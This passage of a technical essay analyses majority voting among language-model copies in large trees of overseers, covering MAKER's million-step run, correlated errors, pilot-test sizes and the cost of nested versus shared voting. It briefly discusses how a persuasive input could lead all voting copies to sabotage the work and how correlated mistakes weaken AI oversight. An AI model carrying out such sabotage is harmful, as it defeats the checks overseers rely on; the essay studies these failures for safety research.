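This holds only if each call covers one step. If each call covers m steps and votes match only when all m steps agree, the cost rises exponentially with m. A copy gets all m steps right with probability (1 − ε)^m. MAKER's designers assumed that the correct reply competes with a single alternative, which has a mistake at one step and occurs with probability ε(1 − ε)^(m−1). The odds between the two are still (1 − ε)/ε, so the lead needed to separate them stays about the same. But together they make up only a fraction (1 − ε)^(m−1) of the replies. The rest add to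 the cost without helping to decide the vote, so the total cost rises by a factor of about 1/(1 − ε)^(m−1). At ε = 0.001, the factor is 2.7 for a thousand steps per call and about 22,000 for ten thousand.

The same arithmetic applies to an overseer who must choose a whole series of subquestions. Voting on one choice at a time takes much less work than voting on the whole series, but it brings back the difficulty Christiano raised of continuing a plan that others began.

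### Mistakes that recur

The formulas assume that every step has the same error rate and that copies err independently. In MAKER's pilot runs, gpt-4.1-mini attempted the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice and got no step wrong both times, which is some evidence for independence. It is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if the error rate is about one in a thousand, each run contained only about ten errors. Even if a quarter of errors recurred, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no repeats among ten.

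The full run was a better test, because one can count the steps at which the first two votes were both wrong. Under the assumptions, there should be at most one or two such steps in the whole puzzle. There were many more with a generous length limit and a program that repaired badly formatted replies.

MAKER reduced the number of repeated mistakes by discarding suspicious replies and asking again. It rejected any reply that was longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) or in the wrong format. Long replies were often a sign that the model's reasoning had become confused and circular, and the error rate jumped to around 10% beyond about 700 tokens. Such replies were too rare to affect the average error rate much, and removing them did not change the required lead. The benefit came almost entirely from fewer repeated mistakes. If a share v of replies passes the filter, filtering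 multiplies the average number of replies requested by 1/v, which is a small increase when v is close to 1.

Even with the filter, one step needed 18 rounds of voting. At a uniform error rate of one in a thousand, a vote that long would practically never occur in a million steps, so this step must have been unusually hard. The program listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and the sample replies show that some copies mistook disk 14, at the bottom of a peg, for the top disk. They therefore moved disk 13 onto that peg, when the only correct move was to take disk 2 off it.

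These copies agreed on the wrong move but wrote down the new position in two different ways, so their votes went to two separate candidates. Counting only the moves would have combined these votes. The correct answer still won, and its lead kept growing when the team later drew more samples. But the step shows how a million-step run could fail at a single place where the copies tend to misread the input in the same way.

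### From the puzzle to a tree of questions

The union bound applies equally to a million decisions in a chain or in a tree, so in that respect the result carries over. But each step in a chain has only one input, and all copies at that step start from the same voted position. In a tree, the copies at a node may or may not share their subanswers, and this greatly affects how much computation the voting takes.

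The copies also didn't have to split questions, which is the overseer's task. Cognizant describes MAKER as flawlessly executing a known plan and leaves planning and generating ideas as the next step. Every step of the puzzle also had one correct reply, so a program could compare replies character by character and the team could measure ε against the correct one. Few questions about economic policy have either property.

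A smaller experiment by the same team is closer to iterated amplification. Copies of gpt-4.1-mini split a multiplication problem into two simpler ones and specified how to recombine the results. Other copies voted on the proposed splits, and the system applied the same procedure to the parts. With enough votes, it solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is evidence that voting can prevent errors in splitting a problem as well as in carrying out the steps, though multiplication has a well-known way to split problems and answers that are easy to check.

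Even for pure execution, voting that works on one puzzle may fail on another. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested the same lead of 3 on Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of n pieces must swap places on a one-dimensional board. They again supplied the strategy and gave each move to separate calls. The solution takes only (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 168 for n = 12. With OpenAI's o4-mini, voting raised the success rate from 14% to 76% at n = 11, but only from zero to 16% at n = 12, and no run with voting succeeded at n = 13.

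With GPT-5.2, voting succeeded every time at n = 14 and 96% of the time at n = 16, but never at n = 15, so length did not cause the failure. The errors were concentrated on a few hard steps, and at n = 15 the model was wrong more than half the time on some of them. When the error rate ε on a step is above 1/2, the gambler's-ruin formula shows that requiring a larger lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win. At ε = 0.6, a lead of 3 gives the wrong answer 77% of the time, and a lead of 12 does so 99% of the time. One such step blocks the whole task, even if the average error rate in a pilot is low.

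Pushkin and Abbé partly fixed this by giving the copies more to do. Where independent votes on a move disagree, their method asks for eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and the one before it, and then votes on that move. Looking ahead sometimes lets a copy notice that its first choice leads to trouble. With o4-mini, the method raised the success rate at n = 13 from zero to 76%, and with GPT-5.2 it solved n = 15 every time. MAKER's cost law favours the smallest possible steps, but it treats ε as given. If a step is so small that a copy loses the context it needs, ε can rise above 1/2 at that step, and further splitting makes the vote fail instead of making it cheaper.

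## Testing whether the copies make the same mistakes

In Checkers Jumping, a few steps that the model usually got wrong were enough to make majority voting fail. A tree with a billion nodes can tolerate almost no questions that the model usually gets wrong, and it is very hard to show in advance that it has none.

### Misleading questions

Call a yes-or-no question misleading if a single copy is more likely to get it wrong than right, and let q be the fraction of the tree's questions that are misleading. Suppose each copy errs with probability θ, above 1/2, on misleading questions and with a small probability ε₀ on all others, and that copies facing the same question err independently. Write M(p, k) for the probability that a majority of k copies is wrong when each errs with probability p. The node error is then

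δ = (1 − q) M(ε₀, k) + q M(θ, k).

More votes lower M(ε₀, k) towards zero but raise M(θ, k) from θ towards 1. The node error therefore approaches q and never falls below qθ, which is more than half of q.

If ε₀ = 0.01, θ = 0.6 and one question in 10,000 is misleading, a single copy's average error rate is 1.006%, so the misleading questions barely affect it. With one call per node, the ten-level tree has about 11 million wrong nodes. With 15 votes it has about 87,000, nearly all of them at misleading questions, and with 101 votes it has about 109,000. To keep the tree error within 1%, the share of misleading questions, q, must be below about 9 × 10⁻¹². The tree's 1.1 billion questions would then include 0.01 misleading ones on average, so a tree would almost always have none.

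For any distribution of error rates across questions, the node error under unlimited voting is the fraction of questions with an error rate above 1/2. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves a matching result, that shared causes of error keep a majority vote's error from approaching zero exactly when they can push the voters' chance of being right below 1/2. If a shared cause raises the error rate on some questions from 1% to 20%, those questions need more votes, but enough votes still settle them correctly.

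### Chance failures and misleading inputs

Christiano made a similar distinction between failures that strike one copy by chance, while other copies given the same question behave well, and inputs that make an agent fail consistently. Reliability amplification deals with the chance failures. He treated the consistent ones as a separate problem, security amplification, and called the inputs that cause them attacks. If a clever argument persuades one copy to sabotage the work, it will probably persuade all ten copies in a vote, and the majority will then favor sabotage.

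A commenter on Christiano's reliability post objected that the scheme needs a small probability of failure on every input, because combining copies makes failure even more likely on inputs where it is already likely. The commenter then saw that Christiano had assigned those inputs to security amplification, but wondered why the agent would ever fail if no input reliably makes it fail.

Language models normally choose each word at random from a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can produce nine correct replies and one slip. This partly answers the commenter's doubt, but the doubt is still a good one because the case for voting depends on how many errors are slips of this kind, which one can measure.

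### A pilot with two copies

Put the same n questions, with known answers, to two copies and count how often both err. Let p be the error rate on a particular question, so that p averages ε over all questions. Both copies err on that question with probability p², and averaging over the questions gives

P(both err) = mean of p² = ε² + Var(p).

If every question has the same error rate, the variance is zero and the expected number of double errors is nε². Apart from random scatter, any excess over nε² measures how much error rates vary between questions. Dividing the excess by nε(1 − ε) gives the correlation between the copies' errors, which is 0 if the question makes no difference and 1 if the copies always fail together.

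Suppose that 1% of questions are misleading, again with θ = 0.6 and ε₀ = 0.01. In a pilot of 10,000 questions, each copy makes about 159 errors. If the errors were independent, two copies would both be wrong on about 2.5 questions. With the mixture of misleading and ordinary questions, both are wrong on about 37, so the test easily detects the problem. If only one question in 10,000 is misleading, the expected counts are 1.0 under independence and 1.4 under the mixture, and the pilot would need about 330,000 questions for the excess to reach twice its random scatter.

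Voting can still work when the excess of double errors is large. Suppose copies never err on half the questions and err 20% of the time on the rest. The pilot would then have about 200 double errors, compared with the 100 expected if errors were independent. This is a bigger excess than in the previous example, but 101 votes per node are enough for the ten-level tree because no question is misleading.

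A popular rule of thumb describes how much the share of correct votes varies, but it is not a reliable guide to how often a large majority is wrong. The rule treats k votes with correlation ρ as equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) applies it to repeated attempts at mathematics problems. The correlation here is 0.11, so the rule implies that no number of votes is worth more than about nine independent ones.

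The pilot should therefore continue on the questions where both copies erred. With 37 such questions, asking 100 more copies about each takes 3,700 calls and shows fairly clearly which questions are misleading. Two copies both fail on a misleading question at least a quarter of the time, so on average this procedure finds at least a quarter of the misleading questions in the sample. The count of steps with two wrong first votes in the MAKER run was the same kind of test.

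### What a clean pilot can certify

If the pilot finds no misleading questions in a sample of n, we can be 95% confident that q, the fraction of questions that are misleading, is below about 3/n. At q = 3/n, the chance of drawing none is (1 − 3/n)^n, or about 5%. This bound assumes that enough copies answer each question to expose every misleading one. With only two copies per question, it weakens to 12/n, since both copies may answer a misleading question wrongly only a quarter of the time.

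The tree needs q ≤ η/N, so the pilot needs about

n = 3N/η

questions. At η = 1% that is 300 times as many as the tree contains, whatever the size of the tree. For ten levels it comes to some 3 × 10¹¹ questions, and somebody has to know the right answer to every one. The number of votes per node grows only with the logarithm of N, but the evidence that voting works has to grow in proportion to N itself. A clean pilot of 10,000 questions supports a tree of 33 nodes, and a clean pilot of a million supports about 3,300 nodes, enough for four levels with ten subquestions each.

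Christiano roughly estimated that ten people, each inventing a query every 30 seconds, would produce about two million a year. He suspected that testers deliberately looking for attacks would find them ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling would. He concluded that it seemed easy to test whether 100 million random queries contain an attack, and he felt fairly safe relying on that many. By the formula above, 100 million clean questions support about 333,000 nodes, or six levels. The ten-level tree needs an assurance about 3,300 times stronger. Attacks are also only one kind of misleading question, since an innocent question can lead most copies to the same mistake.

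A pilot can refute the claim that a very large tree is reliable, but can't establish it. Anyone who makes the claim needs a separate argument that misleading questions don't arise.

### How often language models fail together

Benchmarks show how far current models' errors are from independent, although they cannot measure a q as small as 10⁻¹². Errors are least independent across repeated calls to the same model. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 language models accept or reject about 1,560 items with known answers, including factual claims, computer programs and solutions to mathematics problems. Each model judged every item once with randomness switched off and three times with it on.

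They describe each verdict by a hidden score that is partly common to all voters and partly individual. The latent correlation is the common part's share of the score's variance. For repeated calls to one model, its median was 1.00 and its mean 0.84, and a majority of three calls hardly improved on a single one. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that emulate individual voters. Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters and Llama for 84–90%, and five runs did no better than one for the worst-represented group. The commenter was therefore largely right about tasks like these, where most failures do depend on the input.

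Different models share fewer errors, but still many. Between open models from different families, Li and Hai measured latent correlations of about 0.6. Their formula for the error that remains under unlimited voting is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(1 − ε)/√ρ),

where ρ is now the latent correlation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each voter errs 20% of the time and ρ is 0.6, an unlimited panel still errs 14% of the time.

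When two models are both wrong, they also tend to pick the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from a Stanford leaderboard. When two models both erred, they agreed 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on a second leaderboard, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. These rates show that wrong votes often go to the same answer, but they cover only questions that both models got wrong, so a count of double errors is still needed.

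In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined a measure called error consistency, which for two equally accurate models equals the correlation in the two-copy pilot. Their version counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability that a model gives each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. If this trend continues, better overseers will have a lower ε but will be less useful as checks on one another.

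*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. These comparisons are slightly unfair to voting, because the best model was chosen after seeing the results and lucky guesses inflate the 98.4% figure.

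All these benchmarks are much harder for the models than a node in a well-designed tree should be, and multiple-choice tests often include wrong options designed to look right. The correlations may be lower where errors are rare, but that is no reason to assume they are zero.

### Auditing the disagreements

A better method than counting votes might recover a correct answer that was outvoted. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, built a system for this called AgentAuditor. It splits the written reasoning of three language-model agents into short steps and merges steps that mean the same, forming a tree that branches wherever their reasoning diverges. At each branching point, a language model acting as auditor reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch, then picks the better-supported branch.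 The team trained the auditor on problems with known answers, varying how many agents backed the correct branch so that it would not just learn to choose the majority's branch.

AgentAuditor was about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than majority voting across four benchmarks and four ways of organising the agents. When the majority was wrong and a minority was right, it chose the correct answer 65% of the time on GSM8K (school-level word problems) and 82% on AMC (competition problems). It used 973 tokens per question, 45% fewer than a judge that reads all the reasoning.

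But it also overturned 2.7% of correct majorities on GSM8K and 8.3% on AMC. On GSM8K, auditing therefore helps only if recoverable wrong majorities are at least 4% as common as correct ones. In a large tree they must be far rarer than that, and an auditor that overturns even one correct answer in a thousand would do more harm than good. To avoid this, it would have to leave the majority answer alone unless the vote is close.

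Two further tests, on the question-answering sets MuSiQue and TriviaQA, show that no such method can correct most voting errors. In 83% of the voting errors on MuSiQue and 76% on TriviaQA, none of the three agents had the correct answer. The auditor corrected 65% and 48% of the remaining errors, or about 11% of all voting errors on each set. On MuSiQue, all three agents gave the same answer to 40% of the questions, and that answer was correct only 38% of the time. The scoring required a match with a list of accepted answers, so it may have rejected some correct ones. Even so, a remedy used only when the copies disagree will miss many questions on which they all make the same mistake.

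### What could lower q

Different overseers help if different questions mislead them. Suppose each question has probability q = 0.001 of misleading each overseer, independently of the others. With three overseers, about three questions in a million would mislead at least two of them. Nine overseers would be enough for the ten-level tree.

The measured correlations suggest a much smaller gain. At ε = 0.001 and a latent correlation of 0.6, Li and Hai's formula gives a floor of 3.3 × 10⁻⁵. That is 30 times lower than a single overseer's error rate, but it still means about 37,000 wrong nodes. No number of overseers could reach the ten-level target unless the latent correlation were below about 0.21. These figures are only a rough guide because they extrapolate far beyond the 400 or so items per task behind the estimates.

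Mixing overseers needn't add calls, because the votes a node already requires can be divided among them. The expense is in building or training several good ones, and a weak one raises the average error. Near-duplicates add little. *Hidden Clones* (2026) calculates that a large family of very similar models contributes about one effective vote, and proposes combining each family's answers into a single vote. People and machines may differ more than two machines do, as they did in most of the datasets Berger and colleagues used.

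Rewording the question is the remedy that takes the least work. It replaces the error rate for one wording with an average over several, so voting works on a question if most of the wordings don't cause the mistake. It looks like this could work for the disk that MAKER's copies misread, since the problem was how the program listed the disks. Rewording may not help with errors of reasoning.

Nitarach tested varied instructions on 50 olympiad-level problems, with a vote among eight attempts at each problem. When all eight attempts used the same instructions, the model averaged 39.3 correct answers over 21 runs (standard deviation 1.7). Three mixtures of different strategies scored 40, 40 and 38. Each mixture was run only once, so the test could have missed a gain of a point or two, but varied instructions are unlikely to have halved the errors. A smaller model with the same number of attempts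 averaged only 31, so the overseer's quality mattered far more than the variety of the instructions.

A different decomposition can go further, because it may avoid the misleading subquestion altogether. The look-ahead that Pushkin and Abbé used is a mild version of this, and it corrected steps on which voting failed. But each new decomposition needs its own subanswers. If every node above the bottom level uses two sets of ten subquestions instead of one, the ten-level tree grows to 539 billion nodes, 485 times its original size. Using three decompositions only at the root triples the tree's size. A majority of the three results then guards against errors anywhere below the root, provided that each of the three trees is usually right and that they seldom contain the same misleading questions.

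Christiano hoped to achieve security amplification by splitting questions until they were too simple to mislead anyone. Each copy would read only part of a message that contained a dangerous argument. He later added that this technique, meta-execution, can't work on its own.

Taken far enough, this approach yields an overseer who answers only the billion or so most common simple queries. Testers could in principle check the whole list, using about 1/300 as many questions as the random pilot and leaving no statistical doubt about what is on it. But the overseer would be less capable. In Christiano's example of translation, no copy would see a whole sentence, and the quality would suffer. He left open whether enough copies of such a limited overseer could still solve arbitrarily hard problems.

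## How the cost grows with depth

This section again assumes that copies err independently, all with the same call error ε, and that any error in the tree spoils the answer at the root. The running example has ten subquestions per node and ε = 0.5%. Under these assumptions, the number of calls that voting requires in a deep tree depends mostly on whether the copies at a node share subanswers. They can all work from the same ten subanswers, or each copy can ask ten subquestions of its own and have a separate group of copies vote on each. In a ten-level tree, separate subanswers require several thousand times as many calls as shared ones.

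### Repeating the whole tree

The simplest form of redundancy is to run the whole tree several times from scratch and take the majority of the root answers. Each run is one vote, with the error rate of an entire tree, 1 − (1 − ε)^N. A tree with three levels has 111 nodes, and a run goes wrong 43% of the time. Voting still works because this is below one half, but it takes about 250 runs to reduce the root error to 1%. Taking the majority of three copies at every node also reduces it to 1%, with three times the calls of a single run.

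With four levels, Nε is 5.6, and only about one run in 260 has no errors. If the root question is yes-or-no, more runs make the wrong answer more certain to win. If there are many possible answers and flawed runs scatter over them, the right answer could in principle win by plurality, but it takes about 520 runs on average to get even two flawless ones that agree. For the ten-level tree, the number of runs needed to get one flawless run has about 2.4 million digits. Some errors never reach the root, so the true figures are less extreme, but once Nε is well above 1, majority voting is usually unreliable.

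Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, came to the same conclusion about machines built from faulty parts. He wrote that repeating a calculation and taking a majority vote "will not suffice", because faulty parts would also have to count the votes. His reason doesn't apply to a tree whose answers have a standard form, because a short program can count identical answers with practically no errors. Repetition fails in such a tree because the vote happens only at the end, after the errors have accumulated.

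### Shared voting

In shared voting, k copies answer at every node, and all of them read the same voted subanswers. Each subquestion is voted on only once, so a tree of N nodes takes kN calls, k times as many as without voting.

A wrong voted subanswer goes to every copy at the node above, so all of them work from the same false premise and no vote higher up can correct it. Every node therefore has to be right, so the permitted error per node is η/N, which shrinks as the tree grows. Each extra level makes N about b times larger, which by the Chernoff bound adds a constant 2 ln b / ln(1/(4ε(1 − ε))) votes per node. For b = 10, this is 1.2 votes at ε = 0.5% and 4.5 at ε = 10%. The cost multiplier therefore grows only linearly with depth.

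### Nested voting

In nested voting, each of the k copies at a node asks its own b subquestions. Another k copies answer each of those, and each of them again asks b subquestions of its own. The root takes k calls, the next level k · kb, the one after that k · (kb)², and so on, for a total of

k((kb)^L − 1)/(kb − 1).

Dividing by N gives a cost multiplier slightly below k^L. For k = 3 and b = 10, the multiplier in a deep tree is 93% of 3^L.

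These extra calls give each copy at a node its own subtree, so a wrong subanswer misleads only one copy, and the others can outvote it. If an error wins one vote, the votes at higher levels can still correct it.

To see how far this goes for k = 3, let y be one copy's total failure probability, meaning the probability that its answer is wrong either through its own error or because of a wrong subanswer. On the bottom level, y = ε. Higher up, a vote on a subquestion fails if at least two of its three copies are wrong, which has a probability of at most 3y², where y belongs to the level below. The copy relies on b such votes and may also err itself, so by the union bound its own failure probability is at most

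ε + 3by².

If this expression equals y for some value of y, the error can never rise above that value. A copy whose subordinates fail with probability at most y also fails with probability at most y, and the bottom level starts lower, at ε. Solving y = ε + 3by² gives

y = (1 − √(1 − 12bε)) / (6b),

which is a real number only if ε ≤ 1/(12b). Below this threshold the error stays bounded at any depth, and the solution is never more than 2ε. For ten subquestions the threshold is 1/120, or 0.83%. In the running example, y is 0.5% on the bottom level, 0.575% one level up and 0.599% above that, and it settles at 0.613%. Three votes per node are enough for ten levels or a thousand.

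Above the threshold, majority voting eventually fails as the tree gets deeper. If any error spoils the answer and ε = 2%, the root vote is wrong 10% of the time with five levels, 75% with six and practically always with seven. If ε is only slightly above the threshold, at 0.9%, the root error is still about 0.1% with ten levels, and nested voting fails only somewhere between twenty and thirty levels. A successful trial on a shallow tree therefore doesn't prove that the scheme would work on a deeper one.

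More copies per node raise the threshold. With five copies, the threshold is an ε of about 3.8%, but the number of calls in the ten-level tree is multiplied by about 9 million. Shared voting has no such threshold for ε below one half. At ε = 2%, nested votes of three fail completely, but 19 shared votes per node keep the root error within 1%.

### Ten levels both ways

With nested votes of three, the root error of the ten-level tree is about 3y², or 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. The tree takes 61 trillion calls, about 55,000 times the 1.1 billion needed without voting.

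Shared voting needs a node error of 10⁻¹³ to guarantee the same root error. Thirteen votes per node fall just short, bounding the root error at 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, while 15 votes bound it at 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. With 15 votes, shared voting makes 15 times as many calls as the unvoted tree, compared with 55,000 times as many for nested voting, and its root error is about forty times lower.

The table gives the cost multipliers for three depths. The nested scheme has a root error of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ in every row, and each shared scheme has the smallest size that guarantees a root error no higher than that.

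| Levels | Nested, 3 copies | Nested, third copy only on disagreement | Shared, fixed vote | Shared, required lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 7.7 | 7 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 226 | 31 | 9 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 55,000 | 1,030 | 15 | 6.1 |

Early stopping saves far more in a nested tree than in a shared one, because the savings compound with each level. If the third copy runs only when the first two disagree, a node needs 2.01 copies on average instead of 3, which reduces the number of calls by a factor of 53 over ten levels. When the first two do disagree, though, the node above has to wait while the third works through its own complete subtree. Even with early stopping, nested voting takes 170 times as many calls as shared voting with a required lead.

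Nested voting with three copies increases the tree's size as much as raising the branching factor from 10 to 30, so the same number of calls reaches only about ln 10/ln 30, or 68%, of the depth. The 1.1 billion calls of the unvoted ten-level tree are enough for six levels with nested votes of three, or nine with shared voting and a required lead.

The nested multiplier is also largest in deep, narrow trees. A tree with nine levels and ten subquestions per node and a tree with five levels and a hundred subquestions per node both have somewhat over 100 million nodes, but the nested multiplier is about 18,000 for the deep tree and 241 for the wide one. The wide tree needs a better overseer, though, because the threshold falls to 1/1,200 when b = 100.

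### The same recursion in faulty circuits

A very similar recursion appears in von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), which studies networks of "majority organs". Each organ has three inputs, outputs the value that at least two of them carry, and malfunctions with probability ε. According to *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025), animal brains carry out long chains of computation with noisy parts, which had led von Neumann to guess that such networks could be made reliable.

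If each input is wrong with probability y, the output of a majority organ is wrong with probability at most ε + 3y. This bound is always more than y, so errors build up from stage to stage. But if all three inputs are supposed to carry the same value and fail independently, the bound improves to ε + 3y², which can be less than y. Von Neumann therefore built three copies of the whole network behind each stage, so that each majority organ received three independent versions of the same signal. Each further stage roughly tripled the number of components, so a network of depth μ needed about 3^μ of them. He concluded that the procedure was impractical.

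His construction tolerates a component error rate of at most 0.73%, while the condition 1/(12b) would allow 2.8% for components with three inputs. His limit is lower because the voters in his networks can malfunction too. Three voting components feed each working component, so four parts can fail where the tree of overseers has only one. The recursion becomes roughly y = 4ε + 9y², which has a threshold of 1/144, or 0.69%, close to his more exact figure.

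Shannon's worry about who watches the watchman applies to overseers when answers are free-form and a program can't count the votes. If a fallible model has to decide which answers agree, each copy relies on ten such decisions in addition to its own work. If the model errs as often as the overseer does, the threshold for nested voting drops from 1/120 to 1/1,320. In shared voting, a counter that errs once in a million counts leaves about 1,100 wrong nodes in the ten-level tree, however many copies vote.

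Shannon saw two faults in the tripling scheme. It can hold the error at a certain level but can't make it arbitrarily small, and its redundancy is "fantastically high in typical cases". In a tree of overseers, the first fault is easy to fix if the counting is reliable. Asking five copies at the root instead of three lowers the root error from 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ to about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ and multiplies the total number of calls by five-thirds. The redundancy is the main obstacle, although it is less extreme than Shannon's description suggests. He wrote that it grows exponentially with the number of components, while von Neumann's figure is exponential in depth. The two are equivalent in a chain, but in a tree with ten subquestions per node, depth grows only as the logarithm of N, and nested votes of three raise the total from N calls to roughly N^1.48.

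Von Neumann's second scheme, multiplexing, is closer to shared voting. It replaces each wire with a bundle and takes the signal that most wires in the bundle carry, so the redundancy per component does not multiply from stage to stage. Shannon reports von Neumann's estimate that a redundancy of 60,000 to 1 lowers the error of a majority organ from 1/200 to 10⁻²⁰. With a faultless counter, 23 votes would achieve this. Most of the redundancy is needed because the components that count the votes can also fail, and it is unrelated to the similar figure for nested voting in the ten-level tree.

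Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026) apply recursions and thresholds directly to AI systems in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*. They model a task as many linked claims, some of which agents check against one another, and calculate what fraction remains unresolved after each round of messages. They point out that the pattern of connections hardly matters when every agent votes on one common question, but matters a great deal when claims depend on each other. In their model, an agent may abstain or a message may get lost, but no agent asserts anything false.

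If overseers abstained instead of erring, redundancy would require far fewer copies, because one reply would settle a question and a node would fail only if all its copies abstained. Two nested copies would give y = ε + by², with a threshold of ε = 1/(4b), or 2.5% for ten subquestions. Shared voting in the ten-level tree would need 6 copies instead of 15. Training overseers to say that they don't know may therefore be worthwhile, provided that the abstentions replace wrong answers instead of just occurring alongside them.

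### Agreeing on one set of subquestions

Shared voting saves work only if the copies at a node need the same subanswers, so the copies must first agree on a common list of subquestions. Each node above the bottom therefore needs two votes, one on how to split the question and one on the combined answer.

This second round of calls adds little. In a tree with ten subquestions per node, only one node in ten lies above the bottom level, so 15 votes on each decision raise the total from 15N to 16.5N calls. The extra round adds more calls if the overseer asks subquestions one after another, choosing each based on earlier subanswers, as the human expert does in Christiano and colleagues' training scheme. The copies must then vote on each subquestion separately, so every question except the root takes one vote on its wording and one on its answer. The total almost doubles, whatever the value of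 b. The waiting time also increases, because the ten subquestions can no longer run in parallel.

The harder problem is that a question usually has many acceptable splits. Copies asked to divide an economic policy question into ten parts would hardly ever produce the same list twice, so counting identical lists would find no winner. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) shows one way around this in a multiplication experiment with its MAKER system. In the experiment, 2k − 1 copies each proposed a way to split the problem in two, and other copies voted among the proposals until one had k votes. The system solved each part only once. It then gave both results to another 2k − 1 copies, which each combined them, and other copies chose among the combined answers.

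The experiment therefore used shared voting throughout, although each decision takes at least 3k − 1 calls. A node above the bottom level involves two decisions, so with k = 3 it takes at least 16 calls, where a single overseer would need one.

It would take fewer calls to have one copy propose a split and the others judge only whether it is good enough. Judging is a yes-or-no question, so the binomial formulas apply directly, and with 15 judges a split takes about 16 calls. If the judges mistakenly reject a split, the only harm is that another must be proposed. But the copies must recognise a bad split as reliably as they avoid making one, which is far from certain. Some splits look sensible but leave out a crucial consideration, and the omission is easy to miss before anyone has seen the subanswers.

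Meyerson and colleagues describe their results with splitting as preliminary. They leave several problems for future work, including proposals that match only approximately, failures of the matching itself, and success rates that differ between types of step.

### When copies split questions differently

If the copies at a node can't agree, the scheme can keep several splits and answer the subquestions of each. Let g be the average number of different splits per node. Each node then gives rise to gb subquestions on average, and the total becomes

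k((gb)^L − 1)/(gb − 1).

Setting g = 1 gives shared voting, and g = k gives nested voting. The table shows the cost at intermediate values of g for the ten-level tree with 15 votes per node.

| Different splits per node | Cost multiplier |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15 |
| 1.1 | 35 |
| 1.5 | 560 |
| 2 | 7,300 |

Occasional disagreement is manageable. The cost slightly more than doubles if one node in ten keeps two splits, but it rises 37-fold if half of the nodes do. A planner considering shared voting should therefore measure how often copies fail to settle on one split as carefully as they measure the call error.

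Copies forced to agree on one split also share any misleading subquestion in it. Keeping several splits only at the root, or at a few important nodes near it, is a reasonable compromise.

### Reusing answers

The formulas count every node as a separate question, but the same question may appear many times in a large tree. In the comments on Christiano's HCH post, Vaniver noted that a tree for a mathematical conjecture might contain thousands of proofs of the same lemma in different branches. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by the research organisation Ought, proposes saving every response and checking the saved responses before calling the overseer again.

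Tracing a wrong root answer down to a first error still works when several nodes use the same saved answer. The union bound then depends only on the number of different questions, D, and the total number of calls is kD. Suppose that the 1.1 billion nodes of the ten-level tree contain only a million different questions. Eleven votes on each would keep the root error below 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ and take 11 million calls, a hundredth of what the tree takes without voting or reuse. It is unknown how much repetition a real tree would contain, and questions that include all their context will seldom be identical.

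Ought suggests making repetition more common by hiding details. A question can refer to a long list or a document by a pointer, a label that a copy of the overseer opens only if necessary. If the copy decides what to do without opening it, the decision is valid for anything the pointer could stand for, so the scheme can reuse it. For example, a procedure for finding the length of a list doesn't depend on what is in the list.

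The table of reused answers should store only answers chosen by vote. If it stores the response of a single copy, all later copies with the same question receive that response, and a vote among fifteen copies counts one response fifteen times.

A subtler mistake is to add a table of voted answers to a nested scheme without changing the number of votes. When the three copies at a node ask the same subquestions, they get the same subanswers from the table, and nested voting becomes shared voting. This reduces computation but also weakens the protection against errors, because three votes were enough only while the copies relied on separate subtrees. If this happened everywhere in the ten-level tree, the vote itself would go wrong at about 83,000 nodes.

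Ought also mentions training a model to recognise differently worded questions that mean the same thing. This would find many more repetitions, but each lookup could then be wrong too. An error rate of one in a million would again put about 1,100 wrong answers into the ten-level tree. A match should therefore also pass a vote, unless the wording is identical.

### Combining the schemes

Running a few independent trees with shared voting inside each is an inefficient way to reduce random errors. The design is meant to combine the low call count of shared voting with nested voting's ability to keep errors from spreading. Three such trees with ten levels and 11 votes per node take 33 times the calls of the unvoted tree and have a root error of up to 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. A single tree with 13 votes per node does slightly better with 13 times the calls. Independent trees are worth the extra calls only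 if they split the root question differently.

Separate work makes more sense at the bottom of the tree. Suppose each copy on the second-lowest level splits its question in its own way, gets a single unvoted answer to each of its ten subquestions, and combines them, so that the copies vote only on the combined answers. Each of these small trees has 11 nodes and goes wrong at most 5.4% of the time, which 31 copies per question are enough to correct. The whole ten-level tree then takes about 31 times the calls of the unvoted one instead of 15, but for 90% of the splits, the copies no longer have to agree. That may be worth the extra calls when splits are hard to vote on. Separate work can't extend much further up the tree, because if each copy worked separately on the bottom three levels, its answers would be wrong up to 43% of the time, and each vote would need roughly 2,000 copies.

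## When the extra cost of depth can be avoided

In shared voting, the number of votes per node grows with ln N because the union bound counts any wrong node as a failure. But some questions can be answered correctly even when a node is wrong. Suppose someone asks whether any of a thousand clauses in a contract is illegal, and two of them are. Overlooking one of the two doesn't change the answer. For questions like this, a scheme can work with a number of votes per subquestion that hardly depends on the number of subquestions.

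### Noisy queries

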